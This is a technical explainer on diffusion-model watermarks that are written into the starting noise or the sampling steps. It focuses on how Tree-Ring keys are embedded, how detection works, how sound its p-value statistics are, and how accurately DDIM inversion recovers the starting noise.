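# Watermarks carried by the sampling process of diffusion models

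## How diffusion models make images and where a watermark can go

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, usually over tens of steps. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image programs work this way. A watermark for such a model is a signal in its images that people cannot see. A program with the right secret can detect the signal and link the image to the model or user that produced it.

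For decades watermarking meant slightly changing a finished picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) proposed writing a pattern into the random noise from which the picture starts, and other researchers have since altered the steps that turn the noise into a picture. In most of these schemes the detector runs the process backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise, then checks it for the pattern.

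### Why providers mark images

Convincing fakes can spread misinformation or impersonate real people, and a watermark lets a social network, a newsroom or the provider trace a picture to its source. Metadata attached to the file can also record its origin, and an industry coalition called C2PA maintains a standard for this. But *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often strip metadata by accident and can trivially remove it on purpose. The paper also distinguishes tracing a picture's origin from guessing by its appearance whether AI made it. Such guesses are less reliable, and even a correct one doesn't identify which system made the picture.

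Google DeepMind's SynthID is the obvious commercial comparison, although it marks the finished picture and does not change the sampling process. Google announced it in August 2023, and by October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames across Google's services. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content while the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). On 7 October 2026 Google launched a standalone checking site, which Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, described as covering Google's own AI and tools from industry partners. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the site can already read marks from partners OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple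 to follow.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to add machine-readable marks to the output. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give providers of systems that were already on the market until 2 December 2026.

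The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code generally calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is currently enough. The European Commission counts 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Google signed with reservations. Massin (2026) warns in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse the people they are meant to help. The legal duty concerns the output and does not prescribe where in the generating process providers should add the mark.

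### From noise to picture

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It begins with a real image x_0, which to the computer is an array of numbers, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε: an array of the same size whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After t steps of mixing, the noisy image is

x_t = sqrt(ᾱ_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t sets the balance between image and noise at step t. Each step i adds a small, preset amount of noise β_i, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_i) up to step t. It therefore starts near 1, where the image is almost intact, and falls towards 0 at the last step T, where the result is almost pure noise.

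The model is a noise predictor, a neural network written ε_θ. Given a noisy image and the step number, it estimates the noise in the image. Training minimises the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over many images, noise arrays and steps (see the survey *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models*, Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

To generate a picture, the program draws an array x_T of pure Gaussian noise, the starting noise, and works back towards x_0. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) is a widely used method for this. Each of its steps has two halves. The program first uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image, which is the noising formula solved for x_0:

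x̂_0 = (x_t − sqrt(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t)) / sqrt(ᾱ_t).

It then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise again, in the proportions that belong to the next, slightly cleaner step:

x_{t−1} = sqrt(ᾱ_{t−1}) x̂_0 + sqrt(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_t).

A single entry of the array shows the arithmetic. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.25, the entry's current value is 1.00 and the network's estimate of its noise is 0.80. The clean estimate is (1.00 − 0.866 × 0.80) / 0.5, or about 0.61. If ᾱ_{t−1} is 0.36, the new value is 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.8 × 0.80, or about 1.01. The entry has hardly moved, but the clean estimate now makes up a larger part of it. (Real samplers often take smaller steps than this.)

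The program works toward a clean image in steps because its early estimates are poor. When the input is nearly all noise, many pictures are compatible with it, and the network's best guess is a blurred average of them. The steps broadly settle the layout of the scene first and its details later. The whole sequence from x_T to x_0 is called the sampling trajectory. Because the starting noise influences the layout, a mark written into that noise appears, according to Wen and colleagues, as small changes in how the scene is arranged, which a viewer cannot tell from the ordinary variation between random draws.

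### Latents, prompts and guidance

Running all these steps on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed array called the latent. During training, an encoder network turns each image into its latent, and the noising and denoising are done on that latent. At the end of generation, a decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent has 4 layers of 64 by 64 numbers, 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels need. The formulas stay the same, with the latent in place of the image. The compression complicates watermark detection when the detector has to recover the starting noise, because it must first encode the pixels back into a latent, which recovers the original latent only approximately.

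The prompt enters as an additional input to the noise predictor. On its own this tends to give pictures that follow the prompt loosely, so most systems add guidance. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε_without + w (ε_with − ε_without).

With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Users of Stable Diffusion often set w near 7.5, which pushes the image much harder towards the prompt. The path from starting noise to image thus depends on the prompt and on w, and someone who later checks an image found on the web usually knows neither. Wen and colleagues assume that their detector has the model and the secret pattern, but not the prompt, guidance strength or number of steps.

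DDIM is deterministic. For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, one starting noise always gives one image. Other samplers, including the older DDPM method (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), draw fresh noise z at every step. A common formula covers both kinds:

x_{t−1} = sqrt(ᾱ_{t−1}) x̂_0 + sqrt(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ²) ε_θ(x_t) + σ z.

Setting σ to 0 gives DDIM. With a larger σ, the same starting noise can lead to many different images, because the finished image depends less on the starting noise and more on later random draws. A detector that tries to retrace the path doesn't have access to those draws. Watermarks in the starting noise therefore work best with deterministic samplers such as DDIM. This is a mild restriction in practice, since DDIM also needs fewer steps than DDPM to make high-quality images.

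Rectified-flow models such as FLUX mix image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network is trained to predict the direction of that line, ε − x_0, whereas the models above predict the noise. Sampling still starts from Gaussian noise, and the usual sampler is also deterministic, so a provider can mark the starting noise in much the same way.

### Four places for a mark

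A provider can write a mark into the finished pixels, the model's weights, the starting noise or the denoising steps.

A watermark can be added to a finished image without any knowledge of the model that generated it. SynthID-Image does this with two trained networks, one that slightly changes the image and one that detects the changes. Training rewards correct detection after edits such as cropping and compression, and limits how visible the changes can be.

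A watermark can go in a model's weights, the numbers that the network has learned. Duan and colleagues describe methods that mark the training images, so that the model learns to reproduce the marks, and others that adjust an existing model. Stable Signature, a well-known example, briefly retrains the latent decoder so that every picture it produces contains a fixed binary signature. Each new signature requires another round of training, but the decoder keeps adding the signature even after a company publishes its model for anyone to download.

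To add a starting-noise watermark, the provider replaces the ordinary random draw of x_T with one that has a hidden structure determined by a secret key. Other schemes keep the ordinary random draw and adjust the latent, or the rule for the next step, at some point during sampling.

Neither the starting noise nor the sampling rule is part of the trained network. The noise is an input, and the rule is a few lines of code around the network, so a provider can change both without changing any weights. The network must still receive the kind of input it was trained on, and Wen and colleagues caution that a pattern far from Gaussian may disturb the images. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MarkDiffusion*, a software toolkit that collects eight such schemes, say this is the dominant approach to marking latent diffusion models because it needs no retraining or post-processing. Many of the schemes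 do avoid training, but some train an extra component, such as a separate network that reads the mark.

Whoever runs the sampler chooses the starting noise, so a person with a private copy of the model can draw ordinary noise and get unmarked images. A watermark in the starting noise or the sampling steps therefore covers only images that the provider generates on its own machines or with software it controls.

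Google considered marking images during generation and decided against it. Gowal and colleagues argue that such marks are tied to one model's architecture and version, so a company with many models would need many detectors. They also object that detection is slow, because it requires running a diffusion model backwards for each picture, and they expect checks to outnumber markings by several orders of magnitude as search engines and social networks scan most of what people share. They concede that changing finished pixels always reduces quality somewhat, whereas certain schemes that work during generation provably do not, though these may reduce the variety of the pictures. They are defending their own product, but their argument about scale is strong for a company in Google's position. It is much weaker for a provider that has a single model and checks pictures only when somebody complains.

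### Detection and attribution

Detection determines whether a picture carries a provider's mark, while attribution identifies the model or user that produced it. A zero-bit mark, which is only present or absent, is enough for detection. Attribution requires marks that differ, so the provider either gives each model or user a separate key or writes a multi-bit message, such as an account number, into each picture. A 32-bit message has more than four billion possible values.

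Attributing a picture to a particular user is harder than detecting a watermark, and errors have worse consequences. A detector with one key makes one comparison per picture, while a provider that tries a million users' keys makes a million, each of which could match by accident and link the picture to someone who didn't generate it.

### Measuring a detector

A detector typically computes a score for each picture and flags the picture if the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of marked pictures it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

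Suppose a test uses 1,000 unmarked and 1,000 marked pictures. The tester sets the threshold so that 10 unmarked pictures pass it, a false-positive rate of 1%. If 930 marked pictures pass the same threshold, the true-positive rate is 93%. Now suppose the detector scans a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry the mark. It correctly flags about 9,300 of them and wrongly flags about 9,900 of the other 990,000, so more than half of its alarms are false. For this reason, Gowal and colleagues compare methods at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and regard rates well below 1% as the ones that matter in practice. They also insist on a single threshold for all kinds of edited pictures. Setting separate thresholds for blurred and cropped pictures makes a detector look better than it would be in practice, where nobody knows in advance how a picture has been edited.

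Many papers report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can be high even when a detector fails at the low false-positive rate a provider needs. For example, if 1% of unmarked pictures score above every marked picture and the other 99% score below every marked picture, the AUC is 0.99. But a provider that tolerates only 0.1% false positives must set its threshold among that top 1% of unmarked pictures, so it detects no marked pictures.

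For multi-bit watermarks, the usual measure is bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector recovers correctly. Random guessing again scores about 0.5. A message can still contain errors when bit accuracy is high. If each of 64 bits has a 0.99 probability of being correct, independently of the others, all 64 are correct only about 53% of the time. Designers therefore often repeat bits or add error-correcting codes, which use some of the available bits to correct errors in the rest.

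These measures barely separate the leading schemes on unedited images. Pan and colleagues tested seven image watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 200 prompts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Six reached a true-positive rate of 100%. The seventh, SEAL, reached 95% in the toolkit's version and 98% with its designers' own code. A test of this size gives little evidence about false-positive rates far below 1%, because even one false positive in 200 images would exceed such a rate.

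## Tree-Ring: a pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise

Tree-Ring is a zero-bit watermark in the starting noise. It is named after its main key, a set of concentric rings in the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves.

### Writing the key

The Fourier transform takes an array of numbers and returns an array of the same size, in which each entry, or coefficient, belongs to one wave. Low-frequency waves are broad and rise and fall only a few times across the array, while the highest-frequency waves alternate from one entry to the next. For an array x with n rows and n columns, the coefficient for k cycles down the array and l cycles across it is

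F[k, l] = Σ_a Σ_b x[a, b] exp(−2πi (ka + lb)/n).

Each wave's coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle (the phase) gives the position of the crests. The inverse transform adds the waves up and returns the original array.

To mark a picture, the provider follows five steps:

1. Draw ordinary Gaussian starting noise.
2. Take the Fourier transform of one layer of the noise.
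3. Overwrite the coefficients in a disc around the lowest frequencies with the key.
4. Apply the inverse transform.
5. Generate the picture from the result, with the usual sampler and prompt.

Wen and colleagues used a disc of radius 10 in their main tests. In a 64-by-64 layer of Stable Diffusion's latent, this disc covers 317 of the 4,096 coefficients, which is about 2% of the total across all four layers. They wrote the key into the frequencies because a pattern placed directly in the noise might show in the picture. Each coefficient depends on every entry of the layer, so overwriting a few spreads a slight change over the whole layer.

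The key's values must also be on the right scale. Lee and Cho (2025), in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, note that when the noise has variance 1, the real and imaginary parts of the coefficients in a 64-by-64 layer each have a standard deviation of about 45. Values on a very different scale would give the network noise unlike what it was trained on.

Step 4 has a flaw. Starting noise consists of real numbers, and in the transform of a real array, the coefficients at (k, l) and (−k, −l) always have the same real part and opposite imaginary parts. Tree-Ring's keys do not follow this rule, so the inverse transform returns an array with imaginary parts. A diffusion model cannot use these, so the scheme discards them. This averages each coefficient with the complex conjugate of its partner. On a ring, both partners have the same value c, so the average is the real part of c, and the imaginary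 part of the key never reaches the noise.

The detector nevertheless compares the imaginary parts too. When Lee and Cho excluded them, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 0.653 to 0.805, averaged over unedited and edited pictures. Their version of the ring key preserves the symmetry and reached 0.971 with both parts compared. It also confines the key to the central area of the latent, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the symmetry.

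### Reading it back

To check a picture, the detector runs DDIM backwards to estimate the starting noise. It then takes the Fourier transform of the estimate and computes the average distance to the key over the disc D, which contains |D| coefficients:

d = (1/|D|) Σ_{i in D} |k_i − y_i|.

Here k_i is the key's value at position i and y_i is the recovered coefficient. The detector flags the picture as watermarked if d falls below a threshold. A provider can set the threshold by computing d for pictures it already knows to be watermarked or unwatermarked, or it can convert d into a p-value, as described below.

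Running the model backwards requires its weights, so outsiders can check pictures for the mark only through a service offered by the owner. Wen and colleagues see an advantage in this, because someone trying to remove the mark cannot test privately whether the attempt worked. They acknowledge that it also prevents third parties from checking pictures on their own.

### Which edits leave which frequencies alone

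Fourier coefficients suit a watermark because common edits change them in simple ways:

- Rotating an array rotates its transform by the same angle.
- Shifting an array, with entries that leave one side re-entering on the other, changes the phase of each coefficient and leaves its magnitude alone.
- Stretching an array squeezes its transform towards the centre, and shrinking it does the opposite.
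- Adding the same constant to every entry changes only the zero-frequency coefficient, at the very centre.

These rules relate an array to its own transform, but people edit the finished picture, while the detector examines the starting noise. An encoder and many passes through a neural network lie between the two, so there is no mathematical guarantee that a rotated picture leads back to rotated noise. Wen and colleagues found that the properties carried over in their tests, which they call curious. Hwang, Woo and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the result for rotation in *Invisible Watermarks*, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University.

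### Zeros, random values and rings

Wen and colleagues tried three kinds of key, which trade resistance to edits against closeness to ordinary noise.

| Key | Values in the disc | Edits that should leave it intact | Resemblance to Gaussian noise | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 everywhere | Rotations, shifts, crops, stretching | Poor | One |
| Random | A separate Gaussian draw for each coefficient | None of these | Very close | Many |
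| Rings | One Gaussian draw for each ring | Rotations, and to some extent others | Fairly close | Many in principle, few in practice |

A key of zeros resists edits because a disc of zeros looks the same after any rotation, and a change of phase has no effect on a coefficient of zero. But ordinary noise never has such a disc in its low frequencies, so this key differs more than the others from the noise the network was trained on. Every provider that uses it also has the same key, so the watermark can't identify which provider generated an image.

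The values of a random key come from the same kind of distribution as the coefficients they replace, and a provider can draw as many keys as it likes. But rotating the image moves each value to a position where the detector compares it with a different value from the key.

As a compromise, the ring pattern gives all coefficients at about the same distance from the centre one shared value, so rotation maps the pattern onto itself. It protects only partly against other edits, because a shift still changes the phases and so increases the distance to the key. The ring values are Gaussian draws, which keeps the noise closer to a normal distribution than zeros would.

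Rings allow fewer distinct keys than the table might suggest. A pattern of radius 10 has only about ten separate values, however many coefficients they cover. Wen and colleagues left open whether every user could have a separate key. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports that Tree-Ring's detector has difficulty distinguishing keys, and that this finding led to RingID, a later scheme with modified rings. In Lee and Cho's tests with 2,048 possible keys, the detector picked the right one for only 28% to 30% of unedited pictures.

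### From a distance to a p-value

A distance of, say, 0.35 is hard to interpret on its own, so Wen and colleagues wanted a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the key at least this well by chance. If the p-value is correct, flagging pictures with p below 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, with no need to calibrate the detector on thousands of pictures.

The derivation starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption about unmarked pictures. Adding noise turns any picture into something close to Gaussian noise, so Wen and colleagues assume that running the sampler backwards from an unmarked picture also gives Gaussian noise. The recovered coefficients y_i are then independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and some variance σ². The detector estimates the variance separately for each picture:

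σ² = (1/|D|) Σ |y_i|².

It then computes a score η (eta), which uses squared distances because their distribution is easier to work out:

η = (1/σ²) Σ |k_i − y_i|².

Take the coefficients as real numbers for the moment. Under the null hypothesis, each (k_i − y_i)/σ is a Gaussian variable with variance 1 and mean k_i/σ. A sum of squares of such variables follows a noncentral chi-square distribution. That distribution has two parameters: the number of terms, known as the degrees of freedom, and the noncentrality

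λ = (1/σ²) Σ |k_i|²,

which measures how far the means lie from zero. Its average is |D| + λ. A marked picture gives an unusually small η, so the p-value is the probability that a variable with this distribution is no larger than the observed η. Standard statistical software computes it directly.

Suppose, for example, that the key has four real coefficients, (2, −1, 1, −2), and the recovered values are (1.5, −0.8, 1.1, −1.4). The squares of the recovered values add up to 6.06, so σ² = 6.06/4 = 1.515. The recovered values differ from the key by 0.5, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.6. The squares of these differences add up to 0.66, so η = 0.66/1.515 ≈ 0.44. The squares of the key's values add up to 10, so λ = 10/1.515 ≈ 6.6. An unmarked picture would score 4 + 6.6 = 10.6 on average, and the probability that it would score 0.44 or lower is about 0.001.

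Now suppose another picture gives (0.5, 1.4, −1.2, −1.6). These values are about as large as before but are mostly unrelated to the key. They give η ≈ 8.4 and p ≈ 0.42, so the detector would not flag the picture.

Multiplying out the squares makes clear what the score responds to:

η = |D| + λ − (2/σ²) Σ k_i y_i.

The first term is constant because the detector estimates σ² from the same coefficients, so their squares divided by σ² always add up to |D|. For a given σ², the score depends only on the last sum, which is large when the recovered values agree with the key in sign and size. In the first example that sum is 7.7, and the score is again 4 + 6.6 − 10.2 = 0.4.

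This also explains why the test fails for the key of zeros. With every k_i equal to 0, η equals |D| for every picture, marked or not, and the p-value stays near 0.5. Wen and colleagues say that the test does not work for this key. A provider that uses it has to calibrate a threshold on the distance instead. For the other keys, the chi-square distribution would be exact if σ² were known in advance, but it is an approximation because σ² is estimated from the same coefficients.

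A real key has hundreds of coefficients, so the p-values can be far smaller. For four example prompts, Wen and colleagues report p-values between 0.15 and 0.91 without the watermark. With it, the p-values range from about 10⁻¹⁹, for a kayaker in Acadia National Park, to about 10⁻⁶⁰, for an anime dog in Shenandoah.

### Counting real and imaginary parts

The formula in the Tree-Ring paper counts each complex Fourier coefficient as one degree of freedom. According to *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026), the released program instead puts the real and imaginary parts in one list, takes σ to be the standard deviation of that list, and counts each item as one degree of freedom. With radius 10, the 317 coefficients therefore give 634 degrees of freedom.

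That would be the right count if all 634 numbers were independent. But because of the mirror symmetry, nearly every number appears twice, sometimes with its sign reversed, so only 317 are free to vary. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on genuine Gaussian noise. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were not. Computing the score over half of the disc and making the key symmetric made them uniform.

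### Do unmarked pictures lead back to Gaussian noise?

Even with correct counting, the test relies on a null hypothesis that the entries of the noise recovered from an unwatermarked image are independent and Gaussian. Wen and colleagues support this with a histogram of the noise recovered from a natural image, which has the expected bell shape. But a histogram discards the position of every value, so its shape is no evidence that the entries are independent. For example, sorting a Gaussian array from smallest to largest would produce a smooth gradient with exactly the same histogram.

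Recovered noise can be too smooth. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) measures this by averaging the squared differences between neighbouring entries in small patches. The average is predictable when the entries are independent and Gaussian, and lower when neighbouring entries are correlated. Smoothness is a particular concern for Tree-Ring because a smooth array has extra strength in its low frequencies, where the key lies.

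Gesny and colleagues tested the null hypothesis on 1,300 real photographs. The p-values were abnormally low, even after the correction for symmetry, so a provider that trusted them would wrongly flag more photographs as watermarked than it intended. This is evidence against treating the published p-value as a guarantee. The problem matters most at very low false-positive rates, where a provider has too few test pictures to check the claim directly.

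The test's p-values can also be too high. For the model Stable Diffusion XL, Tamim and colleagues use a cutoff of p = 0.0261, which an earlier calibration had matched to a false-positive rate of 1%. With correct p-values, the cutoff would have been 0.01. The test therefore produced fewer false positives than its p-values implied on the pictures in that calibration, but more on Gesny and colleagues' photographs.

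Gesny and colleagues propose a p-value that avoids assumptions about pictures. It is the probability that a randomly drawn ring key would match a given picture at least as well as the real key does. The provider draws the keys, so it knows their distribution exactly. With the picture fixed, each ring's score depends only on the distance between the key's value and the average of the recovered coefficients on that ring. The total is a weighted sum of noncentral chi-square variables plus a constant, and an established numerical method gives its lower tail. This p-value suits a provider that draws a new key for each user. It is less useful to a provider with one permanent key, who needs to know how often that key will match other people's photographs.

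A provider can set its detection threshold using unmarked images, but it needs many of them. With only 100, the one or two highest scores determine a 1% threshold. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked images to set a nominal 1% threshold, and Tree-Ring's actual false-positive rate averaged 1.7% across the test conditions.

### Tests on unedited pictures

Wen and colleagues tested the scheme on Stable Diffusion 2 and on a model that generates 256-by-256 pictures of the object categories in ImageNet, a large image collection. Generation and detection each took 50 steps on both models. Stable Diffusion ran with a guidance strength of 7.5, and the detector used an empty prompt. Each run compared 1,000 marked pictures with 1,000 unmarked ones, and the results are averages over five runs.

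The Tree-Ring paper measures picture quality with the FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the average and spread of an image-recognition network's responses to generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better. The paper computes it from 5,000 pictures for Stable Diffusion and 10,000 for the ImageNet model. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and a higher score is better.

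| Model | Key | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | No mark | – | – | 25.29 | 0.363 |
| | Zeros | 0.999 | 0.999 | 26.56 | 0.356 |
| | Random | 1.000 | 1.000 | 25.47 | 0.363 |
| | Rings | 1.000 | 1.000 | 25.93 | 0.364 |
| ImageNet model | No mark | – | – | 17.73 | – |
| | Zeros | 0.999 | 1.000 | 18.78 | – |
| | Random | 0.999 | 1.000 | 18.68 | – |
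| | Rings | 0.999 | 0.999 | 17.68 | – |

Detection was almost perfect with every key. Two older watermarks for finished pictures, DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN, did equally well, so any advantage of Tree-Ring has to appear after people edit the pictures. The zeros key reduced quality the most on both models, as its departure from Gaussian noise would suggest. Wen and colleagues expected the random key to reduce it the least. It did on Stable Diffusion, but on the ImageNet model it reduced quality nearly as much as the zeros key.

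Hwang and colleagues repeated the Stable Diffusion test with 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures and got an AUC of 1.000, a true-positive rate of 0.996 and an FID of 24.63. Gesny and colleagues corrected the original p-value, which misstates the strength of the signal, and applied a much stricter standard. On unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, with their own settings for the size and placement of the rings, the detector still found 90% of the marks at a false-positive rate of about 2 in a trillion.

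Lee and Cho, who also develop competing schemes, got weaker results. In their 2025 paper, the true-positive rate on unedited pictures was between 0.940 and 0.957, depending on the prompts, although they used a larger radius of 14. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (Lee and Cho, 2026) summarises a later study of theirs, which found low detectability before any editing. The rates were 0.25 and 0.32 after two kinds of AI editing, which had changed them little. Lee and Cho blame the discarded imaginary parts. But the original scheme discards them too, and two other groups detected its mark almost perfectly, so a difference in code or settings seems a more likely reason for such a large gap.

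Tree-Ring probably reduces image quality slightly. Lee and Cho report that it raised the FID by 1.18 in a comparison based on 1,000 pictures. In the same comparison, several other watermarks appeared to improve the FID, one of them by 0.79. A watermark has no obvious way to improve a picture, so differences of less than about one point are weak evidence of a change in quality at that sample size.

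### Radius, guidance and number of steps

Wen and colleagues also varied the main settings for the ring key, averaging the results over unedited and edited pictures. A larger disc made the mark easier to detect but lowered picture quality. They considered a disc radius of 16 a reasonable balance, although their main tests used 10.

The detector doesn't have the prompt, so its estimate of the starting noise gets worse as guidance increases, which should make detection harder. Wen and colleagues tested guidance strengths from 2 to 18, a wider range than the 5 to 15 that usually works best for their model. The mark remained reliably detectable even at 18, so a provider can let users choose the strength.

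The number of steps mattered less than they expected. They varied the number separately for generation and detection, with 400 pictures per run, and the AUC fell only slightly when the two numbers differed widely. Detection seemed a little better with fewer detection steps or more generation steps. Using fewer detection steps would reduce the computation needed for checking, but by how much depends on the model. Gesny and colleagues found four backward steps sufficient for the newer models FLUX and Sana, while Stable Diffusion 2 needed 50.

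### An invisible mark that changes the picture

The same random draw produces visibly different pictures with and without the Tree-Ring key. Gesny and colleagues describe the difference as a "drastic change of composition", although Wen and colleagues call their watermark "truly invisible". Hwang and colleagues cite measurements in which the average pixel distance between marked and unmarked versions of a picture was 117.58 for Tree-Ring, compared with 17.40 for StegaStamp, which adds a faint signal to a finished picture.

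The claim that Tree-Ring's watermark is invisible rests on the lack of an unmarked original, since the provider generates only the marked picture. The watermark gives the picture a different layout from the one the unmodified noise would have produced, but a viewer can't tell this from the marked picture alone. StegaStamp instead adds its signal to an existing picture, so a viewer who had both versions could look for the signal.

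Once the provider switches the watermark on, a user who has saved a random seed to recreate a particular picture will get a different one. Users who type a prompt and accept the result won't notice any loss.

The argument also covers only single pictures. A provider that reuses a key puts the same values in the same low frequencies every time, so a large collection of pictures can reveal a pattern that is hidden in any one of them. Gesny and colleagues found a distinct pattern when they averaged the differences between marked and unmarked pictures for a fixed key. *Hidden in the Noise* warns that attackers can exploit such systematic shifts, and that they can approximate the pattern better as they collect more marked pictures.

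## Recovering the starting noise from an image

Wen and colleagues found that running DDIM backwards works well enough for Tree-Ring even without the prompt, and later schemes adopted the method. But its estimates of the starting noise are rough, and each check requires running a large network many times. Researchers have since measured where the errors come from and cut the number of runs from about 50 to one.

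### Running a DDIM step backwards

Putting the clean estimate from the first half of a DDIM step into the second half turns the step into a single formula:

x_{t−1} = γ_t x_t + φ_t ε_θ(x_t),

with γ_t = sqrt(ᾱ_{t−1}/ᾱ_t) and φ_t = sqrt(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) − γ_t sqrt(1 − ᾱ_t). Both numbers come from the noise schedule and are the same for every picture. φ_t is negative because the step removes noise. Solving for the noisier latent gives

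x_t = (x_{t−1} − φ_t ε_θ(x_t)) / γ_t.

A program cannot evaluate this directly, because the network's input on the right is the same x_t that the program is trying to find. DDIM inversion gives the network the latent it already has:

x_t ≈ (x_{t−1} − φ_t ε_θ(x_{t−1})) / γ_t.

The inversion formula assumes that the predicted noise barely changes between adjacent steps, which is more accurate when the steps are small. The detector encodes the image into a latent and applies the formula repeatedly until it reaches the starting noise, x_T.

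In the earlier single-entry example, ᾱ_t was 0.25 and ᾱ_{t−1} was 0.36, so γ_t is 1.2 and φ_t is about −0.24. The sampler moved the entry from 1.00 to about 1.01. If the network again predicts noise of 0.80 when given the cleaner latent, the inverse step returns exactly 1.00. If it predicts 0.75, the result is 0.99. An error of 0.01 is harmless alone, but the detector takes dozens of steps, and each one starts from the slightly wrong latent that the previous one produced.

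### How an unknown prompt adds to the error

The formulas above leave out the prompt. The sampler used noise predictions guided by the prompt at strength w, but the detector normally runs the network with an empty prompt. *ROAR* (Wang, Fang et al., 2025) works out how this mismatch affects a single step.

Write ε(x, C) for the noise that the network predicts with prompt C, and ε(x, ∅) for its prediction with an empty prompt. The true latent satisfies

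x_t = (x_{t−1} − φ_t {ε(x_t, ∅) + w[ε(x_t, C) − ε(x_t, ∅)]}) / γ_t,

while the detector computes

x′_t = (x_{t−1} − φ_t ε(x_{t−1}, ∅)) / γ_t.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error:

x′_t − x_t = (φ_t/γ_t) {w[ε(x_t, C) − ε(x_t, ∅)] + [ε(x_t, ∅) − ε(x_{t−1}, ∅)]}.

The term with w is the prompt's influence on the prediction, magnified by guidance. The other term is the change in the prediction from one step to the next, which DDIM inversion assumes to be negligible.

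Suppose the guided prediction of 0.80 in the example came from predictions of 0.67 with the prompt and 0.65 without it, at w = 7.5, and the network predicts 0.64 for the detector's cleaner latent. The prompt term is then 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.15, and the step term is 0.65 − 0.64 = 0.01. Their sum, multiplied by φ_t/γ_t (about −0.2), puts the entry off by about 0.03, and guidance causes nearly all of that error.

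Taking more steps reduces only the total from the step term. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves φ_t/γ_t at each step. It also halves the step term, because adjacent latents lie closer together, so that term's total falls by about half. The prompt term keeps its size, and its total stays about the same because the smaller φ_t/γ_t offsets the extra steps.

### How large each error is

The estimated noise differs from the true noise because of the image's pass through the decoder and encoder, any damage to it, the missing prompt and guidance, and the size of the steps.

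Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TraceMark-LDM*, isolated the effect of Stable Diffusion 2.1's decoder and encoder on noise recovery. When they inverted the sampler's final latent without decoding it into pixels, the errors in individual noise entries mostly lay between −0.6 and 0.6, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise itself. Decoding the latent into an image and encoding it again made the errors larger, and editing the image made them larger still.

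They also measured how often an entry keeps its sign. Half of all Gaussian values lie at least 0.675 from zero, and over 95% of these large entries came back with the right sign, falling to close to 70% after edits. Only about 55% of the smaller entries kept their sign after edits, which is little better than chance. A watermark that relies on signs should therefore not depend on any one small entry.

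The clearest measurements of how guidance affects recovery come from *OSI* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which inverted unedited images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 50 steps and counted the noise entries with the correct sign. The share was 92.6% at a guidance strength of 1 (no amplification), 85.6% at 7.5 (the usual setting) and 83.1% at 10. Raising the strength from 1 to 7.5 thus roughly doubled the share of wrong signs, from 7.4% to 14.4%.

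In *FARI*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how step size and image damage affect the mean squared error of the recovered noise. Guessing zero everywhere would give an error of 1. On unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the error was 0.21 with 50-step inversion and 0.63 with one-step inversion. After edits such as JPEG compression, blur and added noise, the errors were 0.97 and 0.96, so the extra steps no longer reduced the average error.

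The marks often survive even an error as large as 0.97 because they spread their information over many entries. Yang and colleagues tested Gaussian Shading, which hides a message in the signs of the starting noise, with a 256-bit message. Each bit occupied 64 of the 16,384 entries, and a majority vote after 50-step inversion recovered 97.6% of the bits from the edited pictures.

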